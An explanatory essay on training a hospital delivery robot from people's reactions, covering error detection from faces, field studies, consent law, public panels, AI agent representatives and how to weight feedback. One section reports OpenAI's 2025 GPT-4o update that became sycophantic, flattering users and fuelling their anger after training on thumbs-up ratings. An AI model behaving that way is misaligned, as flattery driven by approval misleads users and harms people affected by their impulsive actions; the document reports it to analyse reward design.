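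But they also found that smiles, which were a large share of the viewers' expressions, did not reliably accompany either good or bad events. Individual expressions also looked much the same whether the taxi lost one point or five. A hospital robot would need to tell the difference between annoying a patient and nearly knocking her over, and a single expression may not be enough.

### How well the programs read strangers

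The software in a hospital robot will usually have no earlier footage of the visitors it meets. Bremers and colleagues, who collected webcam clips of people watching mishaps, reported that their network's detections were correct at least 90% of the time, but the network had trained on other footage of the same people. They also ran four trials, each testing the network on one person left out of the training footage. They did this with three versions of the network, each trained on footage labelled differently. Two did no better than chance, and the third averaged 64%, with a best result of 86%.

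Better equipment has helped a little. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of humans and robots failing, along with uneventful ones, while two infrared cameras on a neckband filmed each viewer's chin and cheeks from below. For people absent from the training data, the best program was right 65.8% of the time about whether they were reacting to a failure. With measurements from an ordinary camera facing the person, the figure was 60.6%. Always answering "neutral" would have been right about 58% of the time, because that share of the footage was neutral.

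Accuracy rose to 84.7% when the program could train on 5% of a person's own footage. This might suit a nurse who works with the robot every day and agrees to a short calibration session. A visitor who passes it once cannot provide that footage, and a hospital can hardly ask every visitor to wear a neckband. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) has a similar limitation. It reports success at detecting repeated errors from one person's reactions, but no test on entirely new people.

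Researchers are now collecting reactions in settings closer to the hospital corridor. *RFM-HRI* (2026) is a dataset of how users react when a medical robot fails while fetching items. In the *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026), researchers try to detect both robot errors and people's anticipation. More such data should improve accuracy in reading strangers' reactions, but a robot that learns from users may still misread people who are trying to get past it.

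Even a detector that is usually right can produce mostly false alarms, because most encounters in a corridor go well. Suppose the robot meets 1,000 people and disturbs 20 of them, and its software correctly classifies two-thirds of each group. It will flag about 13 of the 20 people it disturbed and about 327 of the other 980, so only about 4% of the resulting low rewards will be deserved.

A learning program can still use this signal because it averages over many encounters. Suppose that driving past disturbs 10% of people and waiting disturbs 2%. The same software would flag 36.7% of people when the robot drives past and 34.0% when it waits. Over several thousand encounters of each kind, the difference would be distinguishable from chance, and the robot would correctly learn to wait.

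The averaging works only if the software makes the same mistakes whatever the robot does. If people grin and film the robot as it squeezes past but look bored while it waits, the software may score squeezing past higher than waiting. More data would then make the program more confident in the wrong answer.

### Reactions outside the laboratory

People grin at robots and film them, even when something has gone wrong. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks and programmed it to make occasional mistakes. They studied video of 39 visits by 49 people, during which the robot made 43 errors, some of them unplanned. People reacted to all but one error. They smiled after 60% of the errors, but in 62% of the visits they also smiled when there was no error. A program that treated smiles as approval would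 have rewarded the robot for many of its mistakes.

Much of what people did had nothing to do with the robot. In 38% of visits they used their phones, and they smiled and talked in response to their companions and people walking by. Some reacted because the robot got something right. One person who had seen it fail on an earlier visit leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up when it succeeded. People also disagreed with the designers about what counted as an error. Some thought the robot had made a mistake when it gripped a cup tightly, but the tight grip was intentional.

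Less common reactions were more informative. People grimaced after 21% of errors and froze after 14%, and the researchers recorded neither reaction outside errors. People also physically helped the robot after 44% of errors. A designer could therefore train on grimaces and ignore smiles, but this would miss about four errors in five.

The delay before a reaction makes it harder to connect the reaction with its cause. In the taxi game, Cui and colleagues found that most reactions came within about four seconds of an event. In the hallway, visible reactions came an average of 19 seconds after an error could first be noticed, and the delay varied widely. By then, a delivery robot could have left the patient and met the porter, and its software might attribute her frown to the wrong encounter.

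The people in the hallway were also customers, who had walked up to the robot, ordered a drink and agreed to be filmed. Stiber and colleagues left passers-by out of the analysis. The study provides some of the best evidence on facial reactions outside the laboratory, but it covers users rather than bystanders.

### When people make way

If a hospital ignored faces and rewarded the robot for every encounter without a collision, complaint or long delay, it could be rewarding the robot for adjustments that people made. Pelikan and colleagues recorded about 12 hours of video of delivery robots on the streets of Milton Keynes and Northampton in England. The robots, which were knee-high and weighed about 35 kilograms, often got through because people made room for them.

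In one recording, a restaurant worker is unloading a delivery and putting out traffic cones around an open basement door. As a robot approaches, the worker pulls a trolley out of its way, waits to place the next cone and watches until the robot has passed. The robot interrupts the job for about ten seconds, but a measure based on people's paths would record very little because the worker barely changes position.

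Elsewhere, two pedestrians walking side by side move into single file and squeeze past a lamp post. Another pedestrian, caught between a robot and a post, turns sideways and lifts a bag to fit through. A program that counted only collisions would give the robot a perfect score for all of these encounters.

A window cleaner stops work and steps back to let a robot pass. A person would probably hurry through the gap, but the robot seems to slow down. The cleaner says "come on, then", tells it to hurry up and gives it a small kick. A program given only the kick might classify the cleaner as hostile. The preceding seconds make the kick look more like impatience from someone who had already made way for the robot.

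Pelikan and colleagues conclude that "accommodation does not imply acceptance", which does not go as far as saying that people resented the robots. Pedestrians often make room for one another without minding, and the video cannot show what the restaurant worker felt. But people who make room usually expect something in return, such as a quick passage or a nod, and the robots did not reliably provide it. A smooth encounter therefore shows that people coped with the robot, but someone would have to ask them to learn whether they were content.

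One recording also shows a problem with treating a stopped robot as harmless. A robot brakes suddenly at some markings on the ground, and a pedestrian walking behind almost trips over it. Under the perturbation formula, this stop would have counted as perfectly considerate, because the formula compares every plan with stopping, so a plan to stop always scores zero.

### Checks before a reaction becomes a reward

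A robot can respond to a person's reaction by asking whether something is wrong instead of assuming that it is. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a robot arm that did this while helping people assemble a bench and pack boxes. If a person's face or words suggested a problem, the robot paused and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" It treated the event as an error only if the person confirmed it. If the person said all was well, the software temporarily became less sensitive to facial expressions.

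Fourteen people used this system, and another 14 used one that relied on them to report errors. In the assembly task, both systems caught every error that people noticed, but the one that read reactions took 9.0 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 for the other. People did not seem to mind unnecessary questions, and some took them as a sign that the robot was paying attention. A patient who only wants to get past the robot might mind being stopped and questioned, so in the hospital a staff member could ask a sample of people instead.

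Before the hospital lets a kind of reaction change the robot's policy, it should be able to pass these checks:

- The robot caused the reaction. The assembly robot ignored facial expressions unless it was moving or had moved in the previous three seconds. That rule would filter out many reactions to phones, but it would also discard a patient's annoyance at a parked robot. The hospital could instead compare how people behave at the same spot with the robot moving, parked and absent.
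- People agree with the software's interpretation. Staff can ask patients and visitors soon after an encounter whether the robot got in their way, and compare the answers with the scores. They should include people who made way without any visible reaction.
- The software works on strangers. The hospital should test it on people who were not in the training data, and count false alarms at the rate at which problems really occur. It should also check that the software makes similar mistakes when the robot waits and when it drives past.
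- No reaction means no information. Some people in almost every study barely reacted, even to obvious errors. If the software records a blank face as approval, the robot will learn that it can safely ignore the people who show least.
- Known bad behaviour gets a bad score. Staff can stage a robot parked by the handrail, a sudden stop in front of someone, and a patient waiting against the wall. If any of these scores well, the designers need to change the measure before the robot starts learning from it.
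- The score reflects how serious the event was. If the software cannot distinguish a nuisance from a near-fall, the hospital should use it only for minor choices and rely on fixed limits to prevent injuries.

A reaction that fails these checks can still be useful. If patients keep frowning at the same corner, a staff member can go there and find out why.

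## Consent, notice and representation of the public

Patients can't easily stay out of view of the robot's cameras, though they can decline to answer a staff member who asks about the robot. If the company trains on the recordings, it uses data from people who never agreed to take part, and existing law rarely requires it to ask for their consent.

### The Berkeley ruling

Hirose and colleagues trained robots partly on recordings of people in university offices, some of whom the robots had approached on purpose. They report that they consulted the Committee for Protection of Human Subjects at the University of California, Berkeley, which found that the study did not meet the definition of research with human subjects in 45 CFR 46.102, part of the US policy on research that federal agencies conduct or support. The Army Research Laboratory had paid for some of the work, so the policy would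 have applied if the study had met the definition.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", meaning knowledge that applies beyond the case studied. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information in either of these ways:

- through intervention or interaction. Intervention includes changing a person's surroundings for research purposes, and interaction includes communication or personal contact
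- by obtaining or using identifiable private information. Behaviour is private if the person could reasonably expect nobody to observe or record it, and information is identifiable if the researcher can readily tell whose it is

Hirose and colleagues were clearly doing research, so the ruling must have depended on whether the people in the corridors were human subjects. The researchers do not give the committee's reasons. One possible reason is that people in a shared corridor expect others to see them, so their behaviour there is arguably not private.

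It is harder to argue that the study falls outside the intervention test, because sending a robot towards people looks like changing their surroundings for research purposes, even if the change was small. In a check with five volunteers, the robot trained to approach people kept an average of 2.43 metres away, compared with 2.67 metres for the other version. But the committee could have relied on the words "about whom", since the researchers wanted to know how a robot should drive and were not studying any particular person. The same reading would apply to the 17 people who rated the robot, because they gave information about the robot rather than about themselves.

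This is a defensible reading of the definition, but it leaves out much of what a passer-by might object to. Hirose and colleagues put the dataset online, including images from a 360-degree camera, so other developers can train robots on images of the same people. They mention no signs, consent forms or way to opt out in the paper's main text.

The reasonable-expectation test for privacy also protects people less as cameras spread. Once a hospital posts signs saying that robots record in its corridors, nobody there can reasonably expect to go unrecorded.

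### When a company does the training

A company improving its own product usually falls outside this policy because no federal agency is funding the work and the company wants a better robot rather than generalizable knowledge. The project could count as research if the company worked with a hospital on a study for publication, and some service programmes include research under the federal definition. Separate rules cover trials of medical devices. Outside these cases, the company could train the robot on ten thousand encounters without going to an ethics committee, even though a university researcher might have to go to one to interview ten patients about it.

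Ethics review exists largely because researchers expose some people to risk or intrusion for the benefit of others. A company does the same when it trains a robot on patients and sells it to other hospitals, whether or not it publishes anything. There is still a case for treating companies differently, because businesses constantly watch how people behave and adjust what they sell, and no committee could review every shop that rearranges its shelves.

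### European rules on testing

Article 60 of the EU AI Act contains a consent rule that could apply to companies testing high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before they go on sale. The company must submit a plan to a national authority, and if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the test can normally go ahead. Tests may last six months and can be extended for another six.

Under *Article 61* of the EU AI Act, the "subjects" of a test must give informed consent. The company must first explain the test's aims, any inconvenience, how long they would take part and what rights they have. Subjects can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted.

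Whether this helps the patient with the drip stand depends on what counts as participating, because the Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test. If walking past the robot counts, the company needs consent from her and everyone else in the corridor; otherwise, it may need to ask only the nurse and other users. The EU AI Act's *Recital 141* justifies the safeguards by the possible consequences of testing for individuals, which favours the broader meaning. But that meaning would make it almost impossible to test a robot in an open public place, and Article 60 is meant to make real-world testing possible.

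These rules changed on 27 July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It extended Article 60 to AI in several kinds of regulated product, but not to machinery. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, EU lawmakers moved machinery into the group of products governed mainly by their own sector's law. A delivery robot that counts as machinery would therefore probably come under the EU AI Act's *Article 60a*, which lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests. A state that allows them must keep Article 60's rules on consent, withdrawal and deletion, but it may drop the condition that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

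The amendment also delayed the main duties on high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, describes the delay as covering most of the duties in Chapter III of the Act. Articles 60 and 61 are in another chapter, and Article 61 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, so the consent rule appears to be in force already.

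Even so, Article 60 will often not apply to a robot in a hospital corridor. It covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment narrowed that group by excluding many functions that only make a service more efficient. A company could argue that learning when to wait for a slow walker is one of these functions, although the argument fails if a mistake would endanger someone. Article 60 also covers only the period before a product goes on sale, so it doesn't require anyone's consent for a robot that keeps learning after the hospital has bought it.

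Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act may allow software that detects a porter's frown but not software that infers from it that the porter is annoyed. A European hospital would need legal advice before it used its staff's facial expressions to reward a robot.

### Legitimate interests and the right to object

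Data protection law applies before and after a robot goes on sale. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for using data about anyone it could identify. Consent is one basis, but a company training on passers-by would probably prefer another, called legitimate interests. To rely on legitimate interests, the company has to show that its purpose is lawful, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that the interests of the people recorded do not override its own.

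Making a robot more considerate is a lawful purpose, but the company will find it harder to show that it needs pictures of faces if it could train the robot on people's positions alone. When the company weighs its interests against those of the people recorded, it has to consider whether they would expect this use of their data, and give particular weight to children's interests.

Hospitals face stricter limits because a picture of someone in a gown with a drip stand reveals something about her health, and health data needs a further justification, such as explicit consent. A public hospital may also be unable to rely on legitimate interests, since public bodies can't do so for their official tasks.

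Anyone whose data a company uses on this basis may object for reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop using it unless it can show compelling grounds for continuing. This right is hard for a passer-by to use, because she has to know that the robot recorded her, and the company has to find the recording. Keeping only blurred figures protects her privacy but can make it harder for her to object, because the company may be unable to tell which figure is her, and the law does not require it to collect more data just to find out.

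### Asking everyone, or asking no one

A company would struggle to get everyone's consent even if it wanted to. If 1,000 people pass the robot each day and asking each one for consent takes two minutes, staff would spend more than 33 hours a day asking about encounters that last a few seconds. The robot also has to detect people before anyone can ask their permission, because otherwise it might hit them.

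Requiring consent could also bias the robot's training, because the people who most dislike the robot are probably the most likely to refuse. If the company discards their reactions, the robot will learn mainly from people who are happy to have it around. The patient who is afraid of the robot would then have no influence over how it behaves, even though the rule was intended to protect her.

None of this shows that passers-by have agreed to anything. Someone who walks down a corridor accepts that other people will see her, but she doesn't necessarily accept that a company will keep a recording of her, infer from it what she wanted and sell robots trained on that inference. The company chose to train in a place where asking for consent is difficult, so the difficulty is a weak excuse for not asking.

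The argument that people can stay away if they object is especially weak in a hospital. HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*, a guide to values in human-robot interaction, describes bystanders' presence in hospitals and care homes as unavoidable. It also reports that focus group participants questioned whether nursing home residents can give informed consent to data collection, because some may not understand it well.

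Much of this disagreement comes from treating three decisions as one. The robot has to sense people to keep them safe, and it shouldn't need permission for that. Keeping a record of where people walked, without pictures, is a modest intrusion, so clear notice and an easy way to refuse may be enough. Keeping pictures of faces to infer feelings is much closer to studying someone, so the hospital should ask permission first.

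### People who free stuck robots

Some passers-by help robots as well as react to them. In *With a Little Help of Humans*, Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022) studied how people in Tallinn, Estonia, spontaneously helped commercial delivery robots stuck in snow. They concluded that such help is a reasonable way to deal with the problems robots meet in uncontrolled places, but they also raised ethical questions about commercial technology that relies partly on passers-by to do its job.

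In *Inconsequential Encounters*, a thesis on the same company's robots, Dobrosovestnova (2025) found that people may see this help as care, as work or as an unnecessary dependency. In *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Shin (2026) draws on two field sites in Seoul to argue that what looks like a robot working on its own is a collective achievement.

If helping a stuck robot is work, the company may benefit from it in two ways. It doesn't have to send an employee, and a recording of the rescue could show its engineers where robots get stuck and how to free them. Dobrosovestnova found that feedback from street encounters significantly informs the design of the robots. Bremers and colleagues, by contrast, paid people just to watch videos and react.

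Most people would probably find it odd to be paid for pushing a robot out of a snowdrift, just as they would for holding a door open. An occasional favour needs no contract, but helping becomes more like unpaid labour when a company employs fewer people to rescue its robots because it expects strangers to do it.

One alternative is to signal a remote operator, as the robots used by Hirose and colleagues did when they could not recover from a collision. After several days of retraining, the robots needed about one intervention per hour of driving (0.18 per ten minutes).

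*Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) proposes that robots ask for help playfully. This could make helping more enjoyable, but also make it harder for people to notice that they are doing a company's work.

Another risk is that people come to see helping a robot as a duty. In an interview published by Temple University (2026), the researcher Lindsay Ouellette lists not helping a stuck robot as a category of robot abuse, along with kicking, hacking and graffiti. This category may be useful for describing how people treat robots, but it would be a poor basis for training one. A visitor who walks past a stuck robot has not harmed it and has no obligation to its owner, so the software should not record her as hostile.

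In the hospital, the porter and the cleaner will probably free the robot most often. The hospital pays for their time, but the robot company gets much of the benefit. The hospital's contract with the company could require it to provide remote help and to pay for rescues above an agreed number.

### Notice, another route and deletion

If the hospital can't ask everyone, the simplest substitute is to tell them. A sign by the lift could show what the robot records, whether the company trains on the recordings, who is responsible and how to object. People need to see it before they reach the robot, while they can still turn back. The information Article 61 requires is a good starting point, even where the article doesn't apply. But a small child can't read the sign, and a patient under sedation won't take it in. A patient who has to get to the X-ray department can't act on it, so the sign informs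 them without giving them a real choice.

A route that avoids the robot gives people a choice if it is about as good as the usual one. If the patient can walk 100 metres and the robot-free route adds 80, she has no practical alternative. It would be fairer to make the robot take the detour. The hospital could keep it out of the rehabilitation corridor during walking practice, or turn off its recording of training data there, which would still let it deliver the dressings.

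Deletion on request helps people who object afterwards, but only if the company deletes the data before training on it. Hirose and colleagues retrained their data-collecting robot at the end of each day of deployment. A passer-by who asked for deletion the next morning could have had the pictures removed, but the robot would already have learned from them. Even under Article 60, withdrawing consent does not affect what the company has already done.

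A delay would solve much of this problem. The company could hold recordings for 14 days before training on them, and during that time the patient could ask it to delete everything from the second-floor corridor between 10:00 and 10:15 on Tuesday. She would not have to give her name, and nobody would need to search for her face. Her request would also delete other people's encounters, but the company can spare 15 minutes of data. For requests that arrive after the 14 days, the company could train a fresh model every three months, say, on the recordings it still holds, so that a deleted encounter would stop influencing the robot within about that time.

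### What US rules require in emergency research

Medicine has a stricter substitute for consent for patients who can't be asked, such as people who arrive unconscious after a cardiac arrest and on whom doctors may want to test a treatment. The eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (21 CFR 50.24) sets out when an institutional review board (IRB) may allow this in research regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

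The exception applies only to patients in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the research must offer them a prospect of direct benefit. Consent must be infeasible because of their condition, because treatment can't wait for someone who can legally decide for them, and because researchers can't identify likely patients in advance. It must also be impracticable to do the study without the exception.

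Even then, the researchers have further duties:

- Before the study, the researchers or the board consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come. The researchers also publish their plans, with the risks and expected benefits.
- During the study, an independent committee monitors the data. If they can't get consent from a legal representative in time, the researchers try to reach a family member and ask whether they object.
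- As soon as possible, someone tells the patient or the family about the study and their right to end participation without penalty.
- After the study, the researchers publish the results and the demographic characteristics of the people included.

Training a delivery robot would fail almost every condition of the emergency research exception to consent. Nobody's life depends on the training, and most people in the corridor can say whether they consent. In Relias Media's *You can’t do emergency research in a vacuum*, a practitioner named Goebel warns that researchers can't use the exception just because getting consent is inconvenient. He calls community consultation and public disclosure its two most onerous provisions. A robot company therefore can't cite emergency research as a precedent for replacing consent with a public meeting.

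A company could reasonably reply that its robot is far less risky than an experimental drug. US policy lets review boards waive consent for some research with minimal risk, meaning risk no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life. The robot might meet that standard for a healthy visitor, but this is less clear for a patient two days out of surgery. Lower risk can justify a shorter consultation and a simpler report, but the hospital should still talk to people beforehand and tell them afterwards what it did.

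### Panels and advocates

A single public meeting is unlikely to be enough for a robot that keeps learning, because the company can change what it records or rewards afterwards. A standing panel could review each important change. It might include a patient learning to walk again, someone who uses a wheelchair, a parent, a regular visitor, a porter and a cleaner. The hospital should invite some members directly instead of relying on volunteers, who may be unusually keen on robots or opposed to them. Paying members and covering their travel would help people who couldn't otherwise afford to attend.

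The panel should see evidence as well as hear opinions. If members watch recordings of the robot passing patients, with the faces obscured, the wheelchair user may notice that it leaves too little room for a wheelchair to turn. The panel can also judge choices that individual passers-by never see, such as whether the company may use the recordings in other hospitals.

Some people can't join a panel or explain what they want. US research rules provide for a legally authorised representative, who can consent for someone who can't. In the robot's training, an advocate could speak for unconscious patients, people with advanced dementia, young children and the patient behind the door. Parents may be good advocates for their own children. The nurse knows the patient behind the door, but she also uses the robot and may want it to go faster. A patient advocate who doesn't depend on the robot's success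 would have fewer conflicts of interest.

An advocate can't report what an unconscious patient thinks, so she needs records of missed deliveries, blocked beds and near-collisions, and the right to question the company about them. She should also say when she is relying on what the patient or family told her and when she is relying on her own judgement.

### AI agents as representatives

A panel of twelve people can't include every visitor. Researchers have recently tried giving each person an AI agent that takes part in discussions for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this in a preregistered study, meaning that they put their hypotheses on record before running it. They asked 746 people in the United States to help divide a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. Each person tried three processes,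 in random order and on different topics:

- Direct discussion: the person debated with four AI agents playing other members of the public.
- Agent representative: an AI agent interviewed the person, then debated for them.
- Single AI: one model interviewed the person, considered four mock interviews and wrote the policy alone.

In the first two, a separate AI agent drafted the policy and revised it as the discussion went on.

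Anthis and colleagues report that agent representatives closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That matches the results of their satisfaction questionnaire, but the agents closed only about half of the gap on a ten-point scale, where people rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for an agent representative and 6.1 for the single AI. The agents closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. People generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, although one felt it had been "steamrolled".

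The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions in which AI models played the people represented as well as their agents. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched the one a person had wanted. If pᵢ is the percentage that the person wanted for priority i, and gᵢ is the percentage in the group's budget, then

similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|

Suppose a hospital used this method to decide how much the robot's designers should care about speed, room for walkers, quiet and privacy. The walking patient wants to divide 100 points among these four, in that order, as 10, 60, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 30, 40, 15 and 15. The differences add up to 50, so the similarity is 75.

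People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, and less if they ran on Mistral Large. In the hospital, a visitor who knew these tricks could get more of what he wanted than a patient who asked her agent to be polite. Limits on message length and a rotating speaking order would help, and every agent could run on the same model. In the study with real people, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

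Agents can also agree too easily. In an earlier test, Anthis and colleagues asked agents to write policy statements without a budget, and the agents agreed at the earliest possible point. A hospital that used agents this way might produce a statement that the robot should be considerate. Nobody would oppose that, but it would not specify whether the robot should wait. Dividing a fixed number of points forces people to say what they would give up.

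The study shows that many people find an agent acceptable, but not that agents produce better decisions. Participants dealt only with AI agents, and the budgets were an exercise. The participants were also people who take online surveys, a group that excludes many of the patients who matter most here. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans.

An agent might suit a visitor who has five minutes for an interview but can't attend a meeting. It would suit an unconscious patient much less, because it couldn't interview her and would have to guess her views from those of people like her. A human advocate would also have to guess, but could visit the ward, talk to the family and answer for any decisions. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend using agents to amplify what people say, not to replace them.

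### Consultation without power

Critics argue that public consultation changes nothing if the organisation can ignore the result. In 1969, the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation on a "ladder" by how much power they gave citizens, and classed consultation as tokenism. A hospital could run a panel for a year and then install the software update it had planned from the start. The panel might even do harm, because managers could cite it as evidence of public approval. The results from Anthis and colleagues offer some support for this worry, since people rated two of the processes as quite fair although no real decision depended on them.

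Advice can still change a decision when managers lack information. If nobody has told them that patients need the handrail on the left, one comment from the panel may be enough to get them to move the robot. But if they already know that patients dislike the robot and want faster deliveries anyway, more advice is unlikely to help.

Giving a panel full control would create other problems, because the hospital would remain legally responsible for decisions it could not change. The rules on emergency research offer a compromise in which the community only advises, but an independent board can refuse the study. If the board refuses, it must explain why in writing, and the sponsor must pass the explanation to the FDA and to other boards reviewing similar studies. A company therefore can't quietly take a rejected plan to another hospital. A panel on robots could have similar powers over a few decisions,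 such as what the company may record, while managers kept control of deliveries.

### A procedure for the hospital

Before the robot learns from anyone in the corridor, the hospital could take these steps:

1. List separately what the robot senses, what it stores and what the company trains on. For each item stored, the company should explain why less detailed data would not do.
2. Send the plan to the hospital's ethics committee and data protection officer, even if the company calls it product improvement. Ask for their reasons in writing, so that people can challenge a decision like Berkeley's.
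3. Ask staff and long-stay patients individually before using their reactions. Managers should not learn which employees refused, and patients who refuse should get the same care.
4. For everyone else, store positions without faces, put signs where people can still turn back, and keep part of the building or part of the day free of recording.
5. Hold all recordings for 14 days before training. Accept deletion requests that give only a time and place, by phone, on paper or through any member of staff.
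6. Appoint a panel and an independent advocate for patients who can't speak for themselves. Let either of them pause training for up to 30 days while the hospital investigates a problem.
7. Require the panel's approval before the company records something new, uses old recordings for a new purpose or shares them with other sites. For other recommendations, managers should reply in writing within a month and give reasons if they refuse.
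8. Make the company responsible for freeing stuck robots, and log every rescue by staff, patients or visitors.
9. End the permission to train after six months unless the ethics committee renews it. Before it decides, the hospital should publish what the robot learned, what complaints it received and which decisions the panel changed.

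## Setting the weights of user, patients, staff and passers-by

Even with permission to use people's reactions, the hospital has to decide how to combine them. The nurse wants speed, the patients want room, and the robot can take only one route. The hospital and the company therefore have to give each person's reactions a weight, a number they multiply those reactions by before adding them to everyone else's. Adding up the feedback without weights is also a choice, because it gives the most influence to the people who send the most feedback.

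### Fifteen people and three routes

Suppose the robot can bring the nurse her dressings by three routes. Route A follows the main corridor, past the visitors' seats. Route B is a short cut through the corridor where patients practise walking. Route C goes round by the service lift and is slow.

Staff ask fifteen people how each route would affect them, compared with having someone fetch the dressings by hand. The fifteen are the nurse, two patients who are learning to walk again (one of them with the drip stand), the porter, the cleaner and ten visitors. Answers range from −1 (much worse) to +1 (much better). To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone in a group gives the same answer.

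| Route | Nurse | Each of 2 patients | Each of 2 other staff | Each of 10 visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| B | +1.0 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0 |
| C | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up all fifteen people gives route A a total of 0.6 + 2 × (−0.2) + 2 × 0 + 10 × (−0.1) = −0.8. The next table compares that method with three others.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
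| Count only the nurse | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 | B |
| Add up all the people | −0.8 | −1.4 | −0.4 | C |
| Average each group, then add the four averages | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | A |
| Bar any route that a patient scores below −0.5, then follow the nurse | 0.6 | barred | −0.4 | A |

The same fifteen answers can justify any of the three routes, depending on how they are weighted. Averaging by group favours route A because the nurse is the only person in her group, so her answer counts ten times as much as a visitor's.

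Some of these results depend on the number of visitors. With n visitors, route A's total is 0.2 − 0.1n, so adding up everyone's scores favours A over C whenever there are fewer than six visitors. Group averages don't depend on the number of visitors, but they do depend on how the company divides people into groups. If it uses only two groups, the nurse and everyone else, route B wins with 0.83 to A's 0.50, because the patients' −0.9 almost disappears when averaged with the answers of ten visitors who don't mind.

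Barring routes that harm patients is less sensitive to the exact numbers. Any limit between −0.2 and −0.9 would exclude B and leave A as the nurse's choice. But among the routes that meet the limit, only the nurse's preference counts, even if it rests on a difference of a few seconds.

### When users' approval is the reward

Companies that train products on their customers' ratings give nearly all the weight to the user. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and started withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

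OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights affect how the models behave. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen without anyone altering the primary signal. Suppose, for example, that signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9. If the company multiplies the users' ratings by w and adds them to the primary signal, the honest reply scores 0.8 + 0.4w and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.9w. Training then favours the honest reply if w is below 0.6 and the flattering one if w is above 0.6.

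OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings the company had used in training, so it was poorly suited to revealing the problem. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

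In its earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help a user who later regrets an impulsive decision. It would do less for the colleague who received the angry message, because the colleague's satisfaction still doesn't count. Similarly, nurses who rate the hospital robot after six months may have noticed some, but not all, of the trouble it causes patients.

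### Capping one person's contribution

But counting more people can let one person decide the route. Suppose an eleventh visitor dislikes the robot near the service lift and presses its "bad" button 30 times, and the software counts each press as −1. Route C's total falls from −0.4 to −30.4, so that visitor outvotes the other fifteen people and route A wins with −0.8.

A contribution cap limits how far one person's feedback can move the agent. If the company caps the total effect of each person's button presses at 0.3, the visitor can lower route C only to −0.7, and C wins again. With a cap of 0.5, C falls to −0.9 and loses. Two such visitors can make C lose even with the cap of 0.3, because together they lower it to −1.0.

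Route C originally led by 0.4, so the cap preserves that lead only if the cap times the number of such visitors is less than 0.4. The hospital won't usually know the size of the lead when it sets the cap. The software also has to recognise that all 30 presses came from one person.

A very small cap can distort the ranking if it applies to everything people report. Suppose the company also limits the original fifteen answers to between −0.3 and +0.3. Route A's total becomes −1.1 and route B's −0.9, so B moves from last place to second. The cap has reduced a patient's −0.9 to −0.3, the same score as the cleaner's mild inconvenience. It would be better to cap how often one person can repeat a complaint and leave a single report of serious harm at full strength.

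### Cobot and User M

A chat agent called Cobot also had a persistent trainer, but a friendly one. It operated in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world, mostly in a virtual living room that usually held between five and twenty people. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two people, raising a topic, starting a word game called a roll call, or staying silent. Anyone could type a command to reward or punish it. Cobot also treated some of the community's usual gestures, such as hugs and spanks, as feedback, but gave them less weight than the explicit commands.

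Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that 254 users gave the agent Cobot 3,171 feedback events between May and October 2000. One user, "User M", supplied 594 of them, almost a fifth, while 218 others gave 20 or fewer each.

The researchers had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user, partly because they expected a few people to do most of the training and didn't want them to control its behaviour for everyone. Another reason was that people had different tastes, so the most important thing for Cobot to know was who was there. With a single policy, Cobot would have had to learn this. Separate policies also made learning faster, because Cobot didn't have to represent the presence or absence of about 250 people. Speed mattered because feedback was scarce, and users would lose interest if their training appeared to have no effect.

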